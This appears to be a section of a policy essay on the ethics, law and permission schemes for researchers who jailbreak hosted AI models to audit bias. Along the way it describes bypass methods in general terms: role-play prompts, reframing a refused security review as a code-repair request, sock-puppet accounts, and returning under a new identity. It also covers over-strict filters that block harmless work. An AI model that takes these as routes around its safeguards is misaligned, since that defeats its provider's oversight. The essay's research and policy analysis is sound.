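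A new petition on AI bias would need better evidence than the last one. The most useful witness would be a researcher who was willing to risk her account but dropped a study after a lawyer warned her about Section 1201. Supporters would also have to identify a specific access control and the copyrighted work it protects, which would be easiest for a system prompt. They could also cite the OpenEvidence lawsuit. In 2024, Perlmutter saw no indication that owners of hosted systems had relied on Section 1201 to deter the kind of conduct she was considering. Since then, at least one owner has invoked it over prompts, although against a competitor.

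Even with such evidence, supporters would have to explain what an exemption would achieve, given that providers can still close accounts. If none of the four remaining classes covers AI research, supporters will have to wait for the next regular cycle, whose exemptions would take effect in October 2030.

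## Whether testing against the terms is legitimate

If the sociologist jailbreaks a model to study its biases, she probably commits no federal crime, but she breaks a contract. Whether that is wrong is a moral question, and people who agree about the law still disagree about it. Longpre and colleagues defend such tests, as did the supporters of the copyright exemption for AI research. Their case rests on four premises:

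1. AI systems affect people's chances in life, and someone whom a system treats worse usually cannot see it.
2. Only controlled tests by outsiders reveal this treatment reliably.
3. Some of these tests need prompts or accounts that the provider's terms forbid.
4. The provider has an interest in the result, so its consent cannot decide whether a test is legitimate.

If all four hold, researchers can legitimately run tests that the terms forbid, as long as they act in good faith and limit the harm they do.

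### Unequal treatment that nobody notices

Even opponents of the exemption accepted that AI systems can discriminate unnoticed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) is the transcript of an April 2024 session on the exemption. Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, argued against the exemption but called bias testing "really important." Michael Ayers, a lawyer for the organization that licenses Blu-ray encryption, worried that the exemption might cover a disc player that uses AI to sharpen films, if the sharpening showed people of different races differently. A viewer who saw only the finished picture would have no reason to suspect this. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council called Ayers's scenario a "terrific example" of the research he wanted to protect.

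The stakes also vary. A badly sharpened face matters less than a lost job interview, and even in hiring, a model's answer is not the final decision. This is no reason not to test, because nobody can tell how much an answer matters without knowing what it is. But the case for breaking a rule weakens as the harm becomes smaller or more remote, so it is stronger for a study of hiring software than for a study of which nationalities a chatbot jokes about.

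### Who else could find the bias

Providers test their own models and invite others to do so. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the company's teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic emphasized misuse in cybersecurity, but a company could arrange bias tests in the same way.

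Longpre and colleagues object that the companies choose these testers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, told the U.S. Copyright Office that a few employees could not anticipate problems in law, medicine and schools, where people were already using the models. He guessed that companies had "maybe one or two people" reviewing applications from researchers. The companies have grown enormously since then, but so has the number of uses for their models.

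A business that uses a model can also hire an auditor. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which organizes such tests, explained at the hearing that testers hired to look for bias in a customer's product can discover that the fault lies in the underlying language model, which belongs to another company. The customer's consent does not cover that model, and Cohen said there had been concern about whether to report such flaws at all. Testers may therefore be afraid to tell the company that could fix the flaw.

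Still, the word "only" makes the second premise too strong. A provider can examine its model's internals and its logs of real users' requests, and for some questions the logs are much better evidence than the sociologist's invented résumés. But logs seldom contain two applicants who differ only in race, so they don't replace a controlled test. The public also can't tell from outside whether a provider has looked for bias, or what it found. Outside tests are therefore necessary to check the provider's own, even where they are not the best measurement.

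### When a test needs to break the rules

Most discrimination audits, including the large résumé studies, don't need adversarial prompts. Researchers studying how safety training affects bias in general may learn just as much from an open-weight model, as Himelstein and colleagues showed. A researcher who can answer her question within the rules has no good reason to break them, and in good faith she should try the permitted test first.

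This leaves a smaller set of studies. The sociologist cannot learn from an open-weight model how a particular hosted model would answer the 700 questions it refused. If she wants to know what its users would see if the safeguards failed, she has to get past the refusals or persuade the provider to do it for her.

Some audits have a clearer need for forbidden accounts. Amit Elazari, who runs the policy firm OpenPolicy, told the U.S. Copyright Office that auditors create "sock puppets," invented users with different attributes, and cited the *Sandvig* case as an example. Suppose a chatbot remembers its users and adapts its career advice to them. To find out whether it advises black and white users differently, a researcher needs two accounts with separate histories, which a name typed into a single prompt can't reproduce. SpaceXSI's terms would forbid this, even though the invented users would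 only ask for things that ordinary customers ask for.

### What the provider's consent can settle

A provider that sells its model to employers could lose customers if an audit finds discrimination. Giving it a veto over audits would be like letting landlords choose which fair-housing testers may visit. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a security researcher was acting in good faith. That discretion could allow a company to treat an embarrassing result as a sign of bad faith.

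One objection is that the researcher agreed to the contract, which may have sound reasons behind it. Steven Englund, who represented film, music, video game and news organizations at the hearing, told the U.S. Copyright Office that online services have "very good reasons" to check who their users are, and that limits on use keep some customers from taking scarce computing capacity from others. Longpre replied that the researchers he knew paid for their accounts and used the systems as intended, apart from doing research on them. Paying answers the complaint about freeloading, but it does not entitle a customer to ignore the other conditions.

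A researcher's agreement to the terms carries some moral weight, because she got access by promising to follow them. But the job applicants whom the model will score never agreed to anything, and she cannot waive their interest in knowing how it treats them. She also cannot switch to another product if she dislikes the terms, because this is the one she wants to study.

How much a researcher's promise to follow the terms should bind her depends on what the rule protects. A rate limit protects other customers whatever her research finds, so she wrongs them if she evades it. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing can protect the public from people who probe for dangerous capabilities, but if OpenAI applied it to a harmless résumé audit, it would protect little besides the company's reputation.

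Asking for consent is also difficult in practice. Longpre said that his lab had considered testing OpenAI's systems, emailed the company first and never received a reply. Reed was disappointed, and answered that Longpre could have emailed him or gone through Geiger, who had contacts at Microsoft. He meant this kindly, but a student who has to know an industry lobbyist to get an answer has no dependable way to ask. Advance notice may also spoil an audit, because a provider that knows which account belongs to the auditor could make sure that the auditor's test applicants get equal treatment.

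### What the provider can see

Reed's main argument was that when the traffic arrives, a company cannot tell that the sociologist behind it has good intentions. He called anyone who attacks a system without warning its owner "essentially a potentially malicious hacker." Having worked on the defending side, he said he would have been "remiss in my duties" if he had not put up every possible barrier.

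Longpre and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell researchers from abusers, although they think independent third parties could help. Geiger conceded more, telling the U.S. Copyright Office that providers could keep blocking and suspending unknown testers and that this was "appropriate." He wanted only to protect researchers from copyright liability afterward.

The two sides therefore disagreed less than it seemed. The sociologist may be justified in jailbreaking the model, and the provider may be justified in closing her account, because it doesn't know what she knows. The suspension becomes hard to defend if she explains her study and the provider, with no reason to doubt her, still keeps her out because it dislikes the result.

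Geiger's own example is less persuasive on this point. He described a discrimination researcher who loses her account for prompt injection, then returns with a new email address, a new credit card and software that changes her internet address. Each disguise makes her look more like the abusers the provider is trying to exclude. She has also ignored a decision about her in particular, not a general rule written for millions of customers. She should at least have appealed before coming back.

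Even a researcher with good intentions may help abusers by publishing her prompts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes to judge the severity of a jailbreak by four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. A technique already widely available online scores high on the last criterion, so publishing a jailbreak makes it more severe. Longpre and colleagues worry instead that if bans deter honest researchers but not malicious users, the malicious users may be the only ones studying the flaws.

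The criteria are for cyberattacks, but they also fit the sociologist's role play fairly well. A score for a résumé gives an abuser nothing new. But if the same role play also unlocks advice on fraud, it works for many tasks and is much more dangerous. She may not know whether it does, and finding out would require more jailbreaking. It would be safer to publish the rates of biased answers and share the exact wording of the role play only privately, with researchers who want to check her results, though this would make her study harder to reproduce.

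### The New York Times and the "hacking" of ChatGPT

OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of violating its terms of use after the newspaper sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023. Exhibit J to the complaint contained more than 100 pages of examples of ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes the motion, which alleged that producing the examples took tens of thousands of attempts, a bug, and "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use."

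OpenAI did not accuse The New York Times of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). It used the word "hack", which made a breach of contract sound like a break-in. OpenAI also did not ask the court to dismiss any claim because of the alleged hacking. Its grounds included time limits and its lack of knowledge of specific infringements. Longpre and colleagues therefore overstate this when they write that OpenAI tried to get the suit dismissed on the allegation of hacking.

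The *Times* called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false" and said that it had simply given ChatGPT the first few words or sentences of its articles. It complained in a court filing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), that OpenAI was treating the detection of copying as the offense. If the *Times*'s description of the prompts is accurate, they do not seem deceptive. But the details were still in dispute in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court that March to make the plaintiffs produce the prompts behind Exhibit J and to let it question the consultant who worked on the exhibit.

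The alleged breach did not stop the court from using the evidence. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed several of the news organizations' claims but let them pursue the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him as relying partly on the examples in Exhibit J. He was deciding only whether the claim was plausible enough to continue, not whether the newspaper had obtained the examples properly.

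On September 4, 2026, the parties asked the court to decide the main issues without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) no longer relies on the word "hack" but on measurements. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the plaintiffs' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or 0.00012%. He also sent more than 9,400 "adversarial" prompts of his own about 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of the text. Experts for three of the plaintiffs sent more than 250 million prompts and extracted some text from less than 2.6% of those plaintiffs' works.

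OpenAI argues that no ordinary user would think of using adversarial prompts. This is a good argument about how often people receive copied text, and bias researchers must likewise distinguish ordinary use from behavior under attack. But OpenAI's own expert used adversarial prompts to find out what the models could be made to reproduce, so the company evidently accepts them for that purpose. Even the small rate it gives for ordinary use, 0.00012%, would amount to about 1,200 cases of verbatim copying a week if a billion people each had one conversation a week.

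The dispute also shows that outsiders cannot measure what only a company's logs record. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes how the company fought the demand for the 20 million conversations, citing its users' privacy, before it obeyed a court order to produce them. Privacy is a serious reason to keep conversations confidential, but a researcher without a lawsuit cannot obtain such logs, so it is somewhat unfair to fault her for relying on prompts.

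Testers can have an interest in the result too. The *Times*, for example, wants damages. According to the same page, OpenAI complained in September 2026 that plaintiffs' lawyers had funded a key study without disclosing it; the court granted OpenAI's motion in October, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. These interests are a reason to check testers' work and not to let providers choose who tests them. Anyone can compare a chatbot's answer with the article it copied, whoever wrote the prompt. Bias researchers can let others check their results too by publishing the applications and scores.

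Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on November 2, 2026. The ruling will concern copyright and may not settle whether the newspaper was entitled to prompt ChatGPT as it did.

### Whether anyone jailbroke Claude Fable 5

Both sides in the *Times* case agreed that the newspaper had set out to make ChatGPT copy its articles, but in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, experts disagreed about whether a jailbreak had taken place. The US government barred foreign users from the model on June 12, 2026, three days after its release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it shut the model down for everyone.

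*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had asked the model to review software with known flaws for security problems, and it refused. When they asked it to repair the code instead, it complied, and they turned its answers into test scripts by hand. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review the report, said defenders make such requests every day. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote, "That is not a guardrail bypass." Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she said Anthropic was not paying her.

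However, Kahn points out that the model had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could potentially use the same method to look for weaknesses. In one instance the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic called the technique a bypass. It says it deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A "minor" jailbreak unlocks only these probably harmless requests. More serious ones unlock a specific harmful behavior or, in the worst case, a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. Moussouris and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about the facts than about what to call the technique. The prompt did get past a filter, as Anthropic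 said, but it produced ordinary defensive work, as Moussouris said.

The same ambiguity affects bias research. If the sociologist rewords a refused question and gets an answer, she may have got past a filter that was too strict. A provider could accurately call that a jailbreak in the same narrow sense, even though the answer harmed no one. To decide whether her test was legitimate, one has to look at what she obtained and what she did with it, and the label does not help much with either.

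The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). However, the episode led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests for routine coding. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that defenders were now the ones inconvenienced.

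If the sociologist publicizes a way to make a model produce racial stereotypes, the provider may respond by making the model refuse more questions that mention race. Stereotyped answers would become rarer, but black users asking about their own health or history might also get more refusals, and the next auditor would have more missing data. The sociologist could reduce this risk by reporting the unequal refusals along with the stereotypes, which would give the provider a reason to fix both.

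### How far the comparison with housing testers holds

Defenders of audits often compare them with housing tests, and the comparison is good for ordinary résumé audits. Résumé audits impose even less than housing tests do, because no agent has to spend time showing apartments.

The comparison with housing testers is much weaker for jailbreaks. A housing tester asks what any renter would ask, so her experience shows how renters are treated. A biased answer to a jailbreak prompt might reflect a real bias in the model, or the model might only be following the prompt. Either way, it doesn't show how the model responds to ordinary users. A jailbreak prompt may also be useful to criminals, unlike a housing tester's questions.

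Housing testers also have better legal and institutional support than the sociologist. A government department commissioned the national housing studies, and the statute at issue in *Havens* gave testers a right to truthful answers. No comparable statute gives her a right to a model's unguarded answer. She has to justify her test herself, though the lack of a statute doesn't make it wrong.

If a landlord made every visitor promise not to test for discrimination, people would reasonably suspect him of having something to hide. An AI provider's ban on jailbreaking deserves less suspicion because it also keeps out fraudsters and malware authors.

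An AI provider usually sells a tool that someone else uses to make the decision, so its position differs somewhat from a landlord's. The closest modern equivalent of a housing test is sending a pair of fictitious applications to an employer that screens candidates with AI. That test examines the decision itself and needs no jailbreak, though it may take up a real recruiter's time.

### Legitimate, lawful and permitted

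Both sides in this debate sometimes treat breaking a contract as breaking the law. OpenAI did so when it described a breach of its terms as hacking. Longpre and colleagues do it when they write that the terms "legally" prohibit research, or that only company-selected testers have "legal authorization." A provider can decide what its terms permit but not what is lawful, which is up to courts and legislatures. A test is legitimate if its benefits and methods justify it to the people it affects, including those who never agreed to the terms.

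| Conduct | Permitted by the provider? | Lawful in the United States? | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending invented résumés through a paid API | Usually | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Jailbreaking a model to estimate the bias behind its refusals | No, without authorization | Probably not a crime, but a breach of contract | Sometimes, if no permitted test would answer the question |
| Returning under another name after a written ban | No | Possibly a crime | Hard to defend |
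| Making an assistant reveal other customers' messages in order to compare their treatment | No | Probably not | No |
| Commissioning a bias audit and publishing only the flattering half | Yes | Often | No |

The sociologist's plan belongs in the second row. She has a reasonable case if she tries the indirect tests first, jailbreaks 100 of the refused questions instead of all 700, uses only invented people, and does not circulate the offensive answers or the prompt. She should also tell the provider what she found and accept that it may close her account. Her case would be much weaker if she started with the jailbreak to get a more striking headline.

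## Ways to give researchers permission

The sociologist would break no promise if the provider had allowed her study. Software companies have long given people who look for security flaws a safe harbor, which is a promise not to punish research that meets certain conditions. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers extend it to research on any output their usage policies forbid, including biased output. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the same case to the US government, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Companies have since opened several programs for outside testers, but almost none would cover her jailbreak.

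### A legal promise and a technical one

Under the legal half of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of use that would restrict the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would confirm that she had acted in good faith.

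Under the technical half, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

If the sociologist had only the legal promise, the provider could still close her account halfway through the audit. Waiving the terms would not prevent this if the provider reserves the right to suspend customers for no reason. If she had only the technical promise, she could finish the audit, but the provider could sue her for breach of contract once it saw the results. She probably needs the technical promise more, because a provider can suspend her without going to court.

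Neither promise binds a prosecutor. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company can give up only its own civil claims, and that producing some images is a crime even for a researcher. They want governments to deal with those cases. But a company's promise would probably also help a researcher charged with unauthorized access, since that offense depends on the lack of permission.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay out of other people's data and avoid disrupting the service. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The delay comes from computer security, where it gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. It suits bias research less well, because attackers gain little from learning that a model marks down black applicants, and employers may keep using the model in the meantime. A week or two would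 be enough for the provider to check the sociologist's figures.

Someone also has to decide who counts as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing resources, could approve researchers in advance. Each organization would give its researchers access through its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for academics studying Meta's social media data. A company unwilling to let others decide could instead offer an independent appeal after a suspension, with published criteria, a deadline and reasons for the outcome.

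Advance approval would help an audit more than an appeal would, since even a brief suspension can force a researcher to start again. But people whom no institution will sponsor could still appeal. Longpre and colleagues concede that advance approval could fail if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics. Their most important condition for the legal promise is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

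### Reporting what the test finds

A researcher with permission still has to get her findings to someone who can act on them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarizes three recommendations from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and others: a standard report form with rules of good faith, the two safe harbors, and a central office to pass reports to every affected company and track the repairs. The office is needed because models trained on similar data often share flaws. Longpre said people now either email the developer and hear nothing more, or post the flaw on social media.

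A working version of the form appeared in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a website that accepts reports of any flaw in a general-purpose AI system, including biased output. Users fill in at least six required fields and at most 30, then choose which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report. Reporting to a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. At its release, however, the site could deliver reports to only a few organizations, and users had to download reports for the rest and send them themselves.

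The form suits a jailbreak better than a discrimination audit, because one prompt and one answer can document a jailbreak, while the sociologist would have to attach all her pairs. Reporting is also risky for researchers who have broken the terms, since explaining how they got past a refusal means admitting the breach. FLARE-AI cannot protect them from what the company does after reading the report.

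### What the companies offer

The main programs in late 2026 compare as follows:

| Program | Who may take part | Does bias count? | Are jailbreaks allowed? | May researchers publish? | Is suspension ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researcher access | Affiliated researchers and research nonprofits | Yes | No exemption | Yes | No; they may appeal |
| Anthropic's researcher access | People working on its safety and alignment priorities | Not named | Only with an exemption requested by a staff collaborator | No special rule | No |
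| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Applicants | Case by case at best | No | No rule announced | No promise |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement | No | Yes, on set biology questions | Only with consent | No promise |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Anyone testing a system that an adopting company has put in scope | Probably | Yes, within that scope | Depends on the company | No promise |

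The two access programs mainly provide money. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits and lists "fairness and representation" among the subjects it wants to support. Recipients must still follow the usage policies, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* refers anyone banned over research to the ordinary appeal process. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes papers about its API, specifically including work on bias, but may take action over papers on security or misuse.

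Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar grant of $1,000 for work on AI safety and alignment. It does not mention bias, although an applicant could argue, as the Hacking Policy Council once did, that bias belongs under alignment. Recipients are not exempt from the usage policy, and Anthropic acts when an organization's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds." Because these thresholds are rates, a large, ordinary audit is less likely to reach them, as false flags would be a tiny share of its requests. An account used mainly for jailbreaks would presumably exceed any threshold.

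Anthropic has something close to a technical safe harbor for researchers who already work closely with one of its employees. The employee can request an exemption, and once the company approves it, Anthropic labels the researcher's account. The company can therefore tell its enforcement staff to expect jailbreaks from that account. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 that access depended on connections, as it openly does under this arrangement.

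Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, do authorize some jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden questions, and gives participants free access to a model for testing. It pays only for jailbreaks that get answers to a set of dangerous questions about biology. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 in a private program with a similar purpose. Neither program would pay a researcher for discovering a racial bias, and under Anthropic's nondisclosure agreement she would need permission to publish information about the model she tested.

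OpenAI (2026) opened a broader Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways to evade account restrictions, but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may consider other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps." The sociologist's four-point gap between applicants has no discrete remedy, because it probably comes from many small associations the model learned in training.

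Some bounties have rewarded people for finding bias, usually in short contests. In 2021 Twitter paid outsiders to find bias in the algorithm that cropped its users' photographs. It published the code for them to test, so they did not need to get past safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a standing bounty aimed at discrimination.

Other developers offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and Grok's developer, formerly called xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Google refers people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A researcher who emails about unequal résumé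 scores is unlikely to get a better response.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave do praise one channel, which Anthropic opened after the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline. It accepts reports of jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure. Both work in AI safety testing and want more such channels, but the contrast with Anthropic's biology bounty, which requires secrecy, supports them.

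### Vetted access as a model

AI companies can also loosen the safeguards for approved users, so that they don't need to bypass them. Anthropic's verification programs do this for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI gives selected life-science institutions more detailed answers on sensitive topics but still blocks help with weapons. The institutions need a service agreement with OpenAI, and its usage policies still apply.

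No equivalent seems to exist for bias research, although one would be less dangerous. A provider could give the sociologist a version of the model that answers questions about social groups but keeps its other safeguards. She could then ask all 700 refused questions without a jailbreak, and would no longer have to worry that the adversarial prompt had made the answers more stereotyped. The altered model would still differ from the public one, so she would have to repeat some of the 300 questions the public model had answered and check that the results matched.

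### Who has promised not to sue

OpenAI went furthest toward a legal safe harbor for research on models. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its existing protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." In the bounty rules in force in July 2024, OpenAI promised protection for research on "model issues," including jailbreaks, even though it paid nothing for them. Those rules took precedence over OpenAI's other agreements where they conflicted.

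That promise would help the sociologist a lot if it still holds. But under the same rules, researchers were to test only systems "in scope," and jailbreaks were out of scope. They also had to keep flaws confidential until OpenAI approved publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI's current usage policy also bans unsolicited safety testing. She would be unwise to rely on the 2024 wording without asking OpenAI whether it still applies.

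In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into technical flaws such as SQL injection. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with the content of their answers. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but its promise does not cover finding them. Anthropic also remains the only one who decides what counts as good faith, which is the arrangement Longpre and colleagues most wanted to end.

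HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap in January with a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits a company not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even those who bypass technical protections, and to exempt them from conflicting terms "on a limited basis." It covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome," which surely includes racial bias. However, the researcher must use her findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or "those who use" it, and a rejected job applicant is not a user of the software that rejected him. A company could use this wording to argue that the promise does not cover bias research.

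The commitment does not mention account suspensions. An exemption from the terms implies that the company should not punish a permitted test, but an automated filter would not apply the exemption unless someone had labeled the account. HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterward. But adopting the safe harbor does not change the scope a company has set, so a developer could display the badge and still exclude its model's answers from scope.

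Adoption is also voluntary. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies must opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement of the AI version named no adopters. Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, included the security safe harbor in the settings of a disclosure program it has since retired but left the AI one blank, which does not show what it chose for the replacement program. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* observed that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside testing more tightly. OpenAI, for example, selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which takes some of them five to ten hours a year.

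### What the law could require

Legislation could give researchers access that does not depend on a company's goodwill. The closest existing example is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also study risks to the EU as a whole, which include harm to fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. A national regulator, rather than the company, decides whether they qualify.

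The rule applies only to services that the European Commission has designated and that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It therefore covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot itself or if the chatbot is part of a designated service, as AI answers in a large search engine presumably are. A chatbot that searches the web fits the legal definition of a search engine fairly well, but a model sold to employers through an API does not. Article 40 also provides access to data but not permission to run tests. The sociologist might learn how often a chatbot refused real users' questions about each nationality, but the rule would not allow her to jailbreak it.

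New York City instead makes employers arrange the audit. Since July 2023, they may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no passing score. These audits normally use data on real applicants, whose qualifications differ, so they cannot isolate the effect of race the way tests with matched résumés can. The employer or the software company pays the auditor, and the law gives outsiders no right to test the tool.

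*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found that ten recent American state bills on advanced AI also focus on regulating developers, and that none includes a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research. Michigan's bill, for instance, would require large developers to prepare for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model." That gives developers another reason to block anyone who looks like an attacker, as legitimate testers often do.

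Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that would subject the top developers to independent audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to evaluations by qualified outsiders, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. Both measures would give appointed evaluators access, but it isn't clear that either would help a sociologist who had chosen her own question. A paper presented by the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes that governments favor AI systems open to third-party evaluation when they decide what to buy. This might work faster than a new legal right, because companies that wanted government contracts would have a reason to allow outside evaluation.

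### One researcher's options

Suppose the sociologist teaches at a small college and knows nobody at an AI company. She can apply to OpenAI for credits for her résumé audit, since she has an affiliation and fairness is one of the program's listed topics. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and issues credits to successful applicants about four to six weeks after a review ends. If she applied in January, she would probably have her credits in late April or May. She could also buy access immediately under the same rules, so the program would save her money but give her no extra protection if her audit broke those rules.

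Her plan to jailbreak 100 refused questions is harder to get permission for. OpenAI's program offers no exemption, and its old legal promise may have lapsed. Anthropic would consider an exemption only if she had a collaborator on its staff. She could apply to the biology bounties, but she would have to work on different questions from the ones in her study.

HackerOne's safe harbor might help if she tested an employer's screening software instead. An employer that had adopted the safe harbor and put the software in scope could authorize her to send fictitious applications with hidden text. But the safe harbor covers only systems the employer owns or controls. If the software ran on Claude, the employer's promise would not bind Anthropic, whose own policy forbids prompt injection without its authorization.

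She can still write to the provider, describe the 100 questions and ask for written permission. That permission would be more valuable than any of these programs if it protected her account as well as shielding her from legal action. If she gets no answer, as happened when Longpre's lab wrote to OpenAI, she has to choose between the permitted indirect tests and a jailbreak that could make her lose the account. Without her college post she would have even fewer options, because neither OpenAI's credits nor the EU's data access is open to unaffiliated individuals.

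### Objections to safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues argue that a fraudster would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher, because a legal safe harbor depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterward. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for accounts, because someone with a protected account could do harm before anyone looked into it. The danger depends on what the protection allows. Someone who tricked a provider into relaxing its refusals about nationalities would get some offensive text, which is easy enough to find elsewhere. The case for checking people first is much stronger for research on weapons or cyberattacks.

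Checking requests for exemptions costs money. Anthropic receives thousands of applications for free credits each month and does not reply individually to rejected applicants. If it also had 3,000 requests for exemptions a month and spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take 1,000 hours a month and need about six full-time employees. A large AI company can afford that, but a small one might not be able to. Universities could take over the work, but they would be responsible for any misuse. A university that feared losing access for all its researchers might approve only the safest studies.

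The more serious objection is that permission can make researchers less independent. People who need a company's credits or approval may avoid questions that would embarrass it, and a nondisclosure agreement can keep even a repaired flaw secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend agreements that keep dangerous details confidential but let researchers describe their work publicly once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Most bias research involves no dangerous details, so a company would have little reason to ask for such an agreement.

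An approved account may also have looser filters than other customers' accounts, or get better treatment because the provider recognizes it. The sociologist would then be auditing a service that no employer uses. To check, she could also send some of her ordinary résumé pairs through a regular paid account, which the terms usually allow, and compare the scores.
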